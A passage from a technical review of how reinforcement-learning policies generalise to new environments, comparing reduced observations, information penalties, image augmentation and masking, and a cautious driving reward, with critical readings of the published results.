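| LEAPS program | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.00 |
| PPO, whole grid, convolutional | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 |
| PPO, local view, LSTM | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.32 → 0.02 |
| PPO, local view and last action | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

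The new policy has a perfect score on four tasks at both grid sizes. Its input consists of four yes-or-no perceptions, which have 16 combinations, and the last action, which has five possible values. That makes 80 possible inputs whatever the size of the grid, so a policy that has learned the right response to each of them has nothing new to learn on a larger grid. If the input were the whole grid, almost every state of a 100×100 grid would be new to the policy.

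#### Why the last action matters

The local perceptions alone are not enough. Rajabpour and colleagues show two states that produce the same observation, one with the robot going up a staircase and one with it going down. The same problem arises in the normal climbing routine. If a staircase rises to the right with open space above it, the robot can climb it by repeating four actions: turn left, move, turn right, move.

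| Last action | Ahead | Left | Right | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Wall | Clear | Wall | Turn left |
| Turn left | Clear | Clear | Wall | Move |
| Move | Clear | Clear | Clear | Turn right |
| Turn right | Clear | Clear | Clear | Move |

The last two rows have identical perceptions. In the third row, the robot has just risen above the next step and still faces up. In the fourth, it has turned to face the step. A policy that doesn't receive its last action as input has to treat both states the same way. If it always turns right, it spins on the spot, and if it always moves, it keeps going up and leaves the staircase. With the last action as input, the policy can distinguish the two states, so a network without memory can learn the whole routine.

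#### Why wall-following works at any size

For the maze, Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that a robot with a local view can learn to follow the wall on its right. The strategy has four rules:

1. If the last action was a right turn, move.
2. Otherwise, if the cell to the right is clear, turn right.
3. Otherwise, if the cell ahead is clear, move.
4. Otherwise, turn left.

The first rule requires knowing the last action. Otherwise, a robot that had just turned right at a junction would find the corridor it came from on its right and turn into it.

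Every rule refers only to neighbouring cells, so the rules stay the same when the maze grows. In a maze without loops, the robot goes down each corridor and back until it has been everywhere, so it crosses each link between neighbouring cells at most twice. A 100×100 maze has fewer than 10,000 such links, so the robot makes fewer than 20,000 moves. With at most two turns before each move, it needs fewer than 60,000 of the 100,000 steps the test allows.

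With this strategy, the robot can circle one block of walls forever and never find a marker that lies beside a separate block.

#### Why Harvester fails

The local view is a disadvantage in Harvester. On the small version, the policy that sees the whole grid scores 0.90, while the new policy scores 0.59. Once the robot has cleared its surroundings, it can't tell from its four perceptions where the remaining markers are. To sweep the grid row by row, it would have to turn left at the end of one row and right at the end of the next. It would need to remember which turn is due, because it can't infer this from its last action.

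The robot may have scored 0.04 on the large grid by following the outer wall and collecting every marker on its way. The outermost ring of a 100×100 grid has 396 cells, or about 4% of the total, so this path would score about 0.04. This is only a guess, because the published results do not include the robot's path. No robot could complete the test, because each of the 10,000 markers takes one action to pick up and roughly one more to reach, and the limit is 10,000 steps. Even a perfect robot could collect only about half of the markers.

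#### What the comparison can support

The smaller view may not explain all of the improvement, because the network and the last action changed too, and the older scores come from fewer seeds.

The convolutional policy's zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. Trivedi and colleagues could not run the trained policy on a larger grid, because its input size had changed. For StairClimber and Maze, they report retraining it from scratch on the 100×100 grid. The zeros on these two tasks therefore show that it failed to learn on a large grid, where reward is much harder to find, not that it failed to generalise zero-shot from a small one.

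The LSTM policy is a more useful comparison because it has the same local perceptions as the programs. It scores only 0.13 on the small staircase, and falls from 1.00 to 0.04 in the maze. So a local view is not enough. Something else in the new setup made the difference, such as the last action, the simpler network or the training procedure.

The training procedures did differ. Rajabpour and colleagues trained on every possible placement of the robot and the goal for StairClimber, TopOff and FourCorner, while Trivedi and colleagues drew the starting arrangements at random. Rajabpour and colleagues also searched a grid of 216 combinations of settings and chose among them by training return rather than test score, which is good practice. Four other combinations also generalised perfectly on at least StairClimber, Maze and TopOff, so the result is not due to a single lucky setting.

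Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to both the simpler network and the smaller view, but simpler networks do not always generalise better. Song and colleagues often found smaller generalisation gaps with wider or deeper networks when the observation contained irrelevant features, and larger networks also did better in Procgen. In Karel, the fully connected network may just have the advantage of being easier to train than an LSTM. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* offers a similar explanation. A network may be able to represent a policy that generalises without training ever finding it, and limiting the information it receives makes such a policy easier to find.

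Adding one change at a time would settle most of this. That would mean training the fully connected network with and without the last action, and training the LSTM with the same tuning and starting arrangements.

### Three ways to reduce a grid

*CROP* (Compact Reshaped Observation Processing; Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to such a controlled test. It compares the full grid with three reduced observations, using PPO throughout and eight seeds for each. Let s be the full grid and α the agent's position.

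| Observation | Definition | Input in a 7×9 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Full | s | 63 cells |
| Radius | $s[\alpha - \rho : \alpha + \rho]$ | 5×5 cells around the agent |
| Action | $(s[\alpha + \mu_0], \ldots, s[\alpha + \mu_n])$ | The 4 cells the agent can move to |
| Object | $o_i - \alpha$ for the η nearest cells of each type | 4 pairs of distances |

ρ is the width of the view in each direction, and each μ is the change in position that one action would cause. The object view gives the horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest wall, empty field, hole and goal.

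The agent gains 50 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each step, and loses 50 for falling into a hole, which also ends the episode. Altmann and colleagues trained the policies on a single layout and then moved the holes. All four kinds of policy learned the training layout. In the test layout, the policies with the full view scored about −50 because they typically walked into a hole. The policies with any of the three reduced views scored above 38, which requires taking the shortest safe path.

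Altmann and colleagues also placed the agent in every cell of the test layout and recorded its preferred action. With the full view, it reached the goal only from the neighbouring cell. With the radius view, it took a shortest path from anywhere, although it had always started in the top left corner during training.

This is good evidence against the full view when there is only one training layout, because a network can then memorise where the holes are. It is weaker evidence about which reduced view is best. The differences between the views were larger in random mazes. After training on 100 mazes of 7×7 cells, all three reduced views scored around 40 on a new maze. The full view did well on that maze early in training, but its score later dropped almost to the minimum of −100 while its training score kept improving. The test used only one maze, so the exact scores mean little.

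With 100 training mazes of 11×11 cells, only the radius view had a training return above −50. Its return ended at about −10 in training and about 20 in the single test maze. The action view shows only four cells, so many junctions look identical, and the policy cannot use its last action to tell them apart. The object view gives the direction of the goal but little information about the walls between the agent and the goal. In another test, with one 11×11 maze for training and 100 for testing, the action view generalised best, although its training score was slightly worse than the others and all the test scores were low.

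### Charging for information

In all these methods, the designer decides what to hide before training starts. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, instead let the policy use any part of the observation but charge it for each bit of information. An encoder φ turns the state into an internal representation z, and the policy chooses its action from z alone. A second network, m, predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The training reward is

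$$\tilde{r} = r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda \left[\log m(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\right]$$

where r is the task reward and λ is the price per bit. The term with φ charges for the information that the encoder takes from the new state. The term with m gives a refund for whatever the agent could have predicted without looking. Training adjusts λ to keep the average number of bits within a chosen budget.

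In a simplified example, the representation is one of a few discrete codes. After seeing the new state, the encoder gives one code a probability of 0.8. If the prediction gave that code a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. At 0.5 units of reward per bit, the agent loses 1.5 units. If the prediction had also been 0.8, the penalty would be zero.

The agent can save bits by ignoring details or by choosing situations that are easy to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator that rewards speed and penalises collisions. Policies limited to few bits overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. Policies used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, so staying back saved bits. Limiting the information a policy uses can therefore make it more cautious, even without an explicit reward for caution.

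Penalizing the policy for using information from its observations also helped when the environment changed. On a simulated four-legged robot, policies with a small information budget coped better with heavier body parts and lower friction than a policy without a budget. In another test, Eysenbach and colleagues removed some observations at random and let the agent fill the gaps with its own predictions. All the methods did about equally well with complete observations, but theirs did better than the alternatives when many were missing.

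For a policy with a budget of C bits, they prove a bound on how far its return R in a single sampled environment $\hat{M}$ can differ from its average return over the distribution M:

$$P\left(|R(\hat{M}) - R(M)| > \epsilon\right) \le \frac{C + 1}{2b\epsilon^2 - 1}$$

Here b is the number of random bits that describe each environment. With b at 1,000 and ε at 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for a budget of 1 bit and 0.58 for 10 bits. It applies to environments from the training distribution, so it does not cover out-of-distribution tests.

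Limiting how many bits a policy uses does not guarantee that it keeps the right ones, because a spurious feature can take very few bits. The timer in Sonic is an extreme case. Each reading follows from the one before, so the penalty would count almost none of the timer's information and would hardly discourage the policy from relying on it. A designer who knows that the timer is misleading would do better to cover it. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that policies using few bits often earn less reward in training, and they consider this probably unavoidable.

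### When hiding information destroys the task

Hiding information does harm when it makes states that require different actions look the same, as with the identical doors in Murphy's maze. If two such states are equally common and each has only one correct action, a policy without memory chooses correctly at most half the time, whatever probabilities it assigns to the actions. Ye and colleagues give the example of an enemy that grows stronger over time, which an avatar with a cropped view may not find until it is too late.

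Memory can restore information that the agent observed earlier. The smallest useful memory is the last action, which is enough for the staircase. A short stack of images reveals which way an object is moving, but is too short to count diamonds over a whole game. A recurrent network could count them in principle, but training may not find such a solution. Rajabpour and colleagues tested a recurrent policy in SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two cells wide, where the robot does not always have a wall to follow and needs to remember where it has been. They used PPO with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Over 30 seeds, the policy scored 0.09 on the 20×20 training size and 0.11 on 100×100, so it had not learned the task at either size.

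Memory can also help an agent infer a context it never observes directly. A driver can judge how well the tyres grip from how the car responded to the last few turns of the wheel. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) trains policies to adapt in this way from their recent history, with no information about the context at test time. The method generalised reliably to unseen vehicles in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 and to simulated robots in changing wind.

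Memory cannot replace information that never reached the agent's sensors. *BeyondEgo (2026)* compared humanoid robots that had only their own camera with robots that also had an outside view. In familiar scenes, the success rate was 48.0% with the robot's camera alone and 74.0% or 84.0% with the outside view added, depending on how the network combined the two. Across 200 varied, unfamiliar scenes, it was 23.5% with the robot's camera alone and 49.5% or 55.0% with both views. Removing the outside view in the hope of better generalisation would therefore have more than halved the success rate in unfamiliar scenes.

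## Randomising or masking images

A designer can cover a scoreboard by hand because it stays in one place, but most irrelevant details in a camera image have no fixed position. Researchers have two main ways to stop an image-based policy from relying on backgrounds and colours. Data augmentation varies these features during training so that they no longer predict good actions. The other method trains a second network to mask them.

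### Random convolution

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) places a convolutional layer with random weights in front of the policy network. The layer computes each value of a new image as a weighted sum of 27 values from the old one, taken from the three colour channels of the 3×3 pixels around the same position. Training never adjusts these weights. At every iteration, the algorithm leaves the image unchanged with probability 0.1 and otherwise draws new weights from a normal distribution centred on zero.

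The same weights apply across the whole image. A red wall may turn a uniform dark green, but its boundary with the floor stays in place. Colours and textures therefore vary from one iteration to the next, while shapes and positions mostly stay the same.

Lee and colleagues also penalise the network for responding differently to the original image s and its distorted version f(s):

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h(f(s)) - h(s) \rVert^2\right]$$

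Here h is the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer, and β is 0.002. At test time, the policy averages its action probabilities over ten random distortions of each image.

They tested the method on CoinRun, a platform game in which the character has to reach a coin at the far right. Three policies were trained on one level, and all had a success rate of 100% in training. When only the background changed, the ordinary PPO policy succeeded in 34.6% of episodes, the one trained with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation (colour jitter) in 43.1%, and the one trained with random convolution in 78.1%. The averages come from only three runs, but the advantage of random convolution is far larger than the variation between runs.

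Domain randomisation, the usual alternative, changes colours and textures inside the simulator, so the designer needs access to its rendering. In a three-dimensional maze with new wall and floor styles at test time, PPO scored 55 after training on one style and 218 after training on 16. Random convolution scored 358 after training on only one style.

An image classification test shows more directly that random convolution reduces a network's reliance on a spurious feature. Lee and colleagues trained a network on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy was 40.3% with ordinary training, 70.9% with greyscale images and 84.4% with random convolution.

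### Random overlay

Random convolution treats every part of the image in the same way, so it can't imitate a new background behind an unchanged robot. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* introduced random overlay, which blends the observation o with an unrelated photograph ε:

$$o' = (1 - \alpha)\,o + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

With α at 0.5, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the observation and 40 in the photograph becomes 120. The robot remains visible at half its original contrast, while the clutter around it changes with each photograph. The photographs come from a collection of 1.8 million scenes.

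The same work introduced SODA, a training method based on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a value network, the critic. The two networks share an encoder, which turns images into a smaller set of features. SODA trains the actor and critic on clean images only. In a separate task, the encoder learns to extract from an altered image features from which a small network can predict those of the clean original.

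Without this separation, strong augmentation can prevent a policy from learning at all. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a cube, SAC's training score was 14.5 on clean images and 0.2 with random convolution. SODA scored 14.4 with the same augmentation. But stable training did not guarantee generalisation. When tested with video backgrounds, SODA scored −4.5 after training with random convolution and 13.9 after training with random overlay.

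### Why augmentation can destabilise learning

Value-learning algorithms such as DQN do not know the true return that their network, Q(s, a), should predict for action a in state s. They construct a target from the reward and an estimate for the next state s′:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s', a')$$

$Q_{\text{target}}$ is a copy of the network that changes slowly to keep the targets steady, but augmenting s′ makes them vary. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the copy estimates a value of 100 from the clean next image, which gives a target of 100. If one distortion lowers the estimate to 60 and another raises it to 130, the targets become 60.4 and 129.7. The network is then trained on conflicting targets for the same transition, and the resulting errors feed into later targets.

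DrQ, an earlier method, augments both s and s′, normally by shifting the image a few pixels. Small shifts cause little trouble, but stronger augmentations often do. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) also reports that if every image is augmented, the hardest images dominate the updates, and the network may fail to learn the original task.

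Their method, SVEA, computes the target from a clean image and trains the critic to predict it from both a clean and an augmented version of the current image:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(\tau(s),a) - y\right)^2$$

τ is the augmentation. If the target y is 100 and the critic predicts 98 from the clean image and 90 from the augmented one, the loss is 2 + 50 = 52. Training moves both predictions towards 100, and this target does not depend on how τ distorted the image. The actor trains only on clean images, but it uses the critic's encoder, so it benefits from features that are less sensitive to the distortion.

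Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA and DrQ on a simulated robot arm, with 25 test environments that changed the camera position, colours, lighting and background. Each cell gives the success rate in training, then in the test.

| Method | Reach a mark | Follow a moving mark | Push a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.26 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.89 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
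| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.48 |

Adding random convolution to DrQ improved its test results on two tasks but worsened its training results on all three. SVEA kept almost all of the training performance and had the best test results, though its success rate at pushing the cube still fell by a third. Averaging over several augmented copies can reduce the noise in DrQ's targets, but DrQ then needed about six times as much computing time as SVEA to learn equally fast.

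#### The same problem in PPO

PPO doesn't use these targets, but augmenting images after the agent has acted on them can still distort its updates. PPO divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability when the agent acted. Suppose the agent chose an action with probability 0.5 on a clean image, and the unchanged network gives that action a probability of 0.1 on an augmented copy. The ratio is 0.2 when it should be 1, so PPO treats the policy as if it had changed. Lee and colleagues avoid this mismatch because their agent acts on the distorted images during training.

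Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep augmented images out of the main PPO objective. Their method, DrAC, uses them only in two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \left( \text{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\right] + \left(V(s) - V(f(s))\right)^2 \right)$$

The first penalty measures the difference between the action probabilities for the clean image and its augmented version f(s). The second does the same for V, the estimated return from the state.

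On Procgen, with PPO's average test score set to 100, DrAC scored 138 using the best of eight augmentations for each game. PPO scored 131 when given augmented images without DrAC's correction to the objective, again using the best augmentation for each game. When DrAC picked an augmentation at random before each update, it scored only 103. Choosing a suitable augmentation therefore mattered much more than correcting the objective. According to the results reproduced in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), cropping was best in nine games, colour jitter in three, random convolution in two, and flipping and rotation in one each.

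Raileanu and colleagues also automated the choice of augmentation by favouring those that had recently led to high training returns, and this method scored 140. Ko and Ok (2021), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the option of using no augmentation. They also point out that a policy can reduce penalties like DrAC's to zero by responding the same way to every image. Their alternative trains the network to match a frozen copy of itself, which receives only clean images. This preserves the learned behaviour, so a designer can add the augmentation after ordinary training is finished.

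### Learning what to mask

Masking dims or removes distracting pixels, whereas augmentation leaves them in the input and relies on the network to ignore them. Saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN, 2022) identify important pixels from the gradient of the critic's output, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the predicted return. The designer chooses what share of pixels to discard, often 95% to 98%. The actor still receives the whole image, but an additional network learns to predict the resulting mask from the encoder's features, which pushes the encoder to represent the important parts of the image.

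Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024), in *MaDi*, apply the mask to the image itself, and learn it without labels or a separate loss. Their masker is a network of three convolutional layers that sits before the encoder. It produces a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and multiplies the pixel's colour values by that number:

$$x_i = M(o)_i \, o_i$$

Here o is one frame, M is the masker and $x_i$ is the dimmed pixel. The actor and critic receive only the dimmed frames. The masker has about 10,000 parameters and increases the size of the whole system by 0.2%.

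The masker learns from the gradient of the critic's prediction error, which passes back through the critic and encoder to the masked image, and then to the masker's weights. If the masker hides a pixel that the critic needs to predict the return, the error increases, and the next update tends to make that pixel brighter.

A simplified calculation shows why the masker also learns to hide irrelevant pixels. Suppose the correct value is always 100, and the critic predicts $b + 0.2mv$, where $v$ is the brightness of a background pixel, $m$ is its mask value and $b$ is a number that the critic can adjust. If $v$ is always 50, the critic can set $b$ to $100 - 10m$ and make no error for any $m$, so there is no pressure to hide the pixel. If an overlay makes $v$ either 0 or 100 with equal probability, the same $b$ gives an error of $\pm 10m$. The mean squared error is then $100m^2$, which falls as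 the masker lowers $m$ to darken the pixel. In practice, the critic can also remove the error by reducing the weight of 0.2.

The experiments are consistent with this account. Grooten and colleagues trained policies on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds and tested them with videos as the whole background. A perfect score is about 1,000.

| Method | Augmentation | Mask | Mean test return |
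|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | No | 175 |
| MaDi without overlay | None | Yes | 183 |
| SVEA | Overlay | No | 481 |
| MaDi | Overlay | Yes | 664 |

The mask added 8 points without overlay and 183 with it. The gain varied across tasks. The return rose from 327 to 758 for catching a ball in a cup but fell from 526 to 504 for making a two-legged figure walk.

They also trained a real robot arm to point its camera at a red circle on a monitor. Towards the end of an episode, MaDi earned an average reward per step of 1.95 on the plain screen and 0.74 with unfamiliar videos playing behind the circle. SVEA earned less in both settings, at 1.18 and 0.47. The videos reduced MaDi's reward by more than 60%, and all the policies moved the arm more slowly when the videos were playing.

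### Recent scores

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* gives more recent results on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Its method, T2RD, divides the encoder's output into "content" and "style", and passes only the content to the policy. During training, the content has to meet three requirements:

- It should be the same for a clean image and its augmented version.
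- Content from the augmented image and style from the clean one should together be enough to reconstruct the clean image's features.
- Content from the augmented image and the agent's action should predict the content of the next clean image.

The third requirement is meant to exclude things such as shadows, which can remain after a change of style without being useful for control. The table shows the published returns averaged over five tasks.

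| Method | Year | New colours | Full video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 2020 | 603 | 129 |
| SODA | 2020 | 826 | 428 |
| SVEA | 2021 | 889 | 470 |
| SGQN | 2022 | 845 | 748 |
| T2RD | 2026 | 924 | 703 |

T2RD has the best score in nine of the 15 combinations of task and test, and the highest average in this table for new colours. But SGQN has a higher average on full video backgrounds, despite being four years older. T2RD leads on three of the five tasks there but does much worse at walking, scoring 444 against SGQN's 739. The table omits MaDi because its scores can't be compared directly with these. Grooten and colleagues reran the older methods and often got quite different results for them.

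T2RD also trained on more varied images than SODA and SVEA. It chose between random convolution and random overlay for each batch, while the scores for SODA and SVEA come from overlay alone. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, tested against full video backgrounds, T2RD scored 227 when trained with convolution only, 464 with overlay only and 833 with both. Giving SVEA both augmentations raised its score from 335 to 650. More than half of T2RD's lead over SVEA on this task therefore came from more varied images, and the rest from the new architecture.

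### When augmentation removes something important

All these methods assume that the designer knows which changes should not matter. Hansen and colleagues state the condition for an augmentation τ as

$$Q(\tau(s), a) = Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Altering an image must not change which action the policy should take or the expected return. Raileanu and colleagues note that flipping an image from left to right usually breaks this rule, because the actions for left and right would also have to be swapped.

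Whether changing colours in training images does harm depends on the game. In two example games, an agent meets equal numbers of gold and silver coins and can take or skip each one. Skipping earns 0. In the first game, every coin is worth 1. In the second, gold coins are worth 1 and silver coins −1. An augmentation swaps the two colours in half of the training images.

| Average value of taking a coin that looks | First game | Second game |
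|---|---|---|
| Gold, without augmentation | 1 | 1 |
| Silver, without augmentation | 1 | −1 |
| Gold, with augmentation | 1 | 0 |
| Silver, with augmentation | 1 | 0 |

In the first game, the swap is harmless. In the second, half of the coins that look gold are really silver, so the policy can no longer use colour to tell gold from silver. Its best possible return falls from 0.5 per coin to 0. Adding an equal number of unaltered images would partly fix this, because three quarters of the gold-looking coins would be gold and taking one would be worth 0.5 on average.

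Lee and colleagues acknowledge that random convolution would fail if good and bad objects differed only in colour. They tested a version of CoinRun with good gold coins and bad silver ones, and their method still worked. They suggest that the policy used other clues, such as the coins' locations, since the map never changed. The result is therefore little evidence that the policy could still tell the colours apart. Random convolution is less likely to disrupt matching a key to a door of the same colour, because it changes both in the same way.

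Texture can also matter. A robot that chooses its route by how the terrain looks needs information that T2RD might classify as style and discard. T2RD's developers acknowledge this limitation.

Random cropping can help or hurt a policy, depending on the details of the augmentation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), it was by far the most effective of the augmentations tested on the DeepMind Control Suite. Rahman and Xue (2022), in *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization*, tried it with PPO on four Procgen games: Maze, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball and Jumper. The policies earned no meaningful reward in any of them and did worse than PPO without augmentation. Covering random patches with coloured boxes also lowered PPO's test score in some games.

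This seems to contradict the success of cropping in DrAC, but the two kinds of crop probably differed. Raileanu and colleagues added a 12-pixel border before cropping the image back to its original size. This mostly shifts the picture, whereas an ordinary crop cuts off its edges. In Maze, where the image shows the whole board, the part cut off may include the goal or part of the only route to it. A random crop also does not follow the agent, unlike the agent-centred crops that Ye and colleagues used, so it can remove what is near the agent.

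### When the layout changes

Recolouring an image produces a new view of a state that the agent has already visited, so augmentation imitates a shift in appearance, p(o | s), but not a shift in layout, p(s).

Suppose the exit in every training maze is to the left of the first junction. A policy can then learn to always turn left, which fails in mazes where the exit is on the right. Recolouring the images doesn't prevent this, because left is still the correct action in every copy. DrAC's penalty on differences in action probabilities doesn't prevent it either, because the policy responds identically to every copy and the penalty is zero. Masking doesn't help, because a mask should leave the walls visible.

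Rahman and Xue's method redraws each training image in the visual style of another group of images. It had better median test scores than PPO in all four games, but they expect it to have difficulty when levels differ mainly in structure, such as the arrangement of a maze. DrAC's gains on Procgen do not show that augmentation solves this problem, because new levels there change the artwork as well as the layout, and DrAC also raised the average training score by about 20%. Shifting the image may discourage a policy from memorising absolute positions, but it does not change how the corridors connect. To learn to handle other layouts, the agent needs to experience more states, either in additional levels or by exploring the existing ones more widely.

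## Rewards that make the policy cautious

A policy that learns to drive as fast as its training track allows may have no margin for error on a track with sharper bends. A better observation does not solve this, because the car can still reach a bend too fast when the bend is clearly visible. The designer can instead change the training reward so that the best policy on the training track leaves more room for error. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this idea in the racing simulator TORCS.

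### Halving the reward for progress

The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and controls the steering and acceleration. Rajabpour and colleagues trained it with DDPG for 600 episodes, using the reward

$$r = \beta V \cos\theta - |V \sin\theta| - V|d|$$

V is the car's speed in the direction it faces, θ is the angle between that direction and the track's, and d is the car's distance from the centre line, which the TORCS sensor measures as 0 on the line and 1 or −1 at the track's edges. The first term rewards progress along the track, the second penalises sideways movement, and the third penalises distance from the centre. Earlier work used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5.

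For a car moving forwards, every term contains V, so

$$r = V\left(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\right)$$

Going faster increases the reward only while β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. Suppose V is 50, θ is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and d is 0.3. Then β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d| is 0.481 with β = 1 and −0.0086 with β = 0.5, which makes the reward about 24 and −0.4 respectively. In this position, the car gains by accelerating under the original reward, but under the cautious one it does slightly better to slow down until it has straightened up.

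The cautious reward does not penalise speed as such. On the centre line, with the car pointing straight ahead, the reward is 0.5V and full throttle still earns the most. With β = 0.5 the formula can also be written as

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}V\left(\cos\theta - 2|\sin\theta| - 2|d|\right)$$

The factor of ½ in front does not change which policy is best, so halving β has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling both penalties. The car presumably slows down because holding the centre line through a bend is harder at high speed.

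### Lap times and crashes

Rajabpour and colleagues trained policies on two tracks, G-Track-1 and the more difficult Aalborg, and tested each group on two other tracks. They compared their results with those that *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) reported for networks trained with β = 1 and for NDPS, a method that searches for a short driving program that imitates a trained network. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, or the average distance before a crash.

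| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crash at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crash at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crash at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crash at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

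With the original reward, all three models crashed on every test track. With the cautious reward, 76% of the policies that had learned G-Track-1 finished G-Track-2, and 69% finished E-Road. All four policies that had learned Aalborg finished both of their test tracks. The cautious reward made laps 23 seconds slower on G-Track-1 and 35 seconds slower on Aalborg.

A crash is a crude measure of failure. On average, the original networks covered almost a full lap of Ruudskogen, which is 3,274 metres long, before they crashed, so they could evidently handle most of its bends.

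Three models is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Of the 16 policies that learned G-Track-1 under either reward, six crashed on G-Track-2. If the reward made no difference, there would be a 4% chance that all three policies with the original reward were among those six. The equivalent figure is 3% for Aalborg and either of its test tracks. A bigger weakness is that Rajabpour and colleagues copied the β = 1 results instead of rerunning them, so other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed.

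### The seeds that never learned to drive

The last column of the table excludes most of the training runs. Seventeen of the 30 seeds never learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and 11 of the 15 never learned Aalborg. With every seed included, the success rate is 33% on G-Track-2, 30% on E-Road, and 27% on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen.

Excluding the failures is reasonable when testing whether a competent policy generalises, because a designer can see which policies fail on the training track and discard them before deployment. But the excluded runs still count towards the training the method requires, which on these figures is about four runs at Aalborg for each usable policy.

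The choice also affects comparisons with other work. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) trained 25 DDPG seeds per track and recorded a crash whenever more than half of them failed to finish a lap. By that rule, policies trained with the cautious reward would be recorded as crashing even on their own training tracks. The 2019 policies trained on G-Track are recorded as crashing on E-Road, but up to 12 of the 25 could have finished a lap there. The published table does not give the number that finished. Since 19 had learned G-Track, the share of competent policies that generalised could be anywhere from zero to 63%, and the upper end is close to the 69% for the cautious reward.

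The cautious reward may make learning harder. In the 2019 experiments by Verma and colleagues, 60% of DDPG seeds learned Aalborg, compared with 27% under the cautious reward. Early in training, the car is often at an angle to the track or far from its centre. In those positions, moving earns a negative reward more often with β = 0.5 than with β = 1. A stationary car earns 0, so the policy may learn to barely move. Differences in software or settings could also explain the gap.

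### Is slowness what generalises?

Rajabpour and colleagues started from the hypothesis that programs generalise better because they drive more slowly, which makes sharp bends easier. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* also attributes the improvement to slower driving. The lap times only partly support this explanation.

The NDPS program laps G-Track-1 in 1:01, 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and only seven seconds slower than the original ones, yet it finishes both test tracks. If average speed determined whether a policy finishes, the program should have been more likely to crash than the cautious networks.

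The 2019 experiments provide a closer comparison, because two kinds of policy with nearly the same lap time on G-Track generalised differently. Some of the policies were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their median lap on G-Track was 78.33 seconds, against 78.82 for DDPG. On E-Road, the trees finished in a median of 95 seconds, while most of the DDPG policies crashed.

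These results don't rule out that the policies slow down where it matters, because a car that brakes for bends and accelerates hard on the straights can have the same lap time as one that does neither. Speed on the sharpest bends would be a better test than lap time, but none of these experiments reports it.

Smooth steering is another possible explanation. In 2018, Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the steering commands over a whole race. On G-Track-1 it was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network, and on Aalborg it was 0.25 and 0.90. A car that swings from side to side has less room for error when a bend tightens. The cautious reward may also reduce this swinging, since it doubles the relative penalty for pointing away from the track's direction, but Rajabpour and colleagues did not measure steering.

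The program also adjusts the accelerator to keep the engine near a target speed, which is 0.44 on the sensor's scale when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. It uses the same targets on every track, so it cannot learn to drive at full throttle wherever the training track permits, as a network can.

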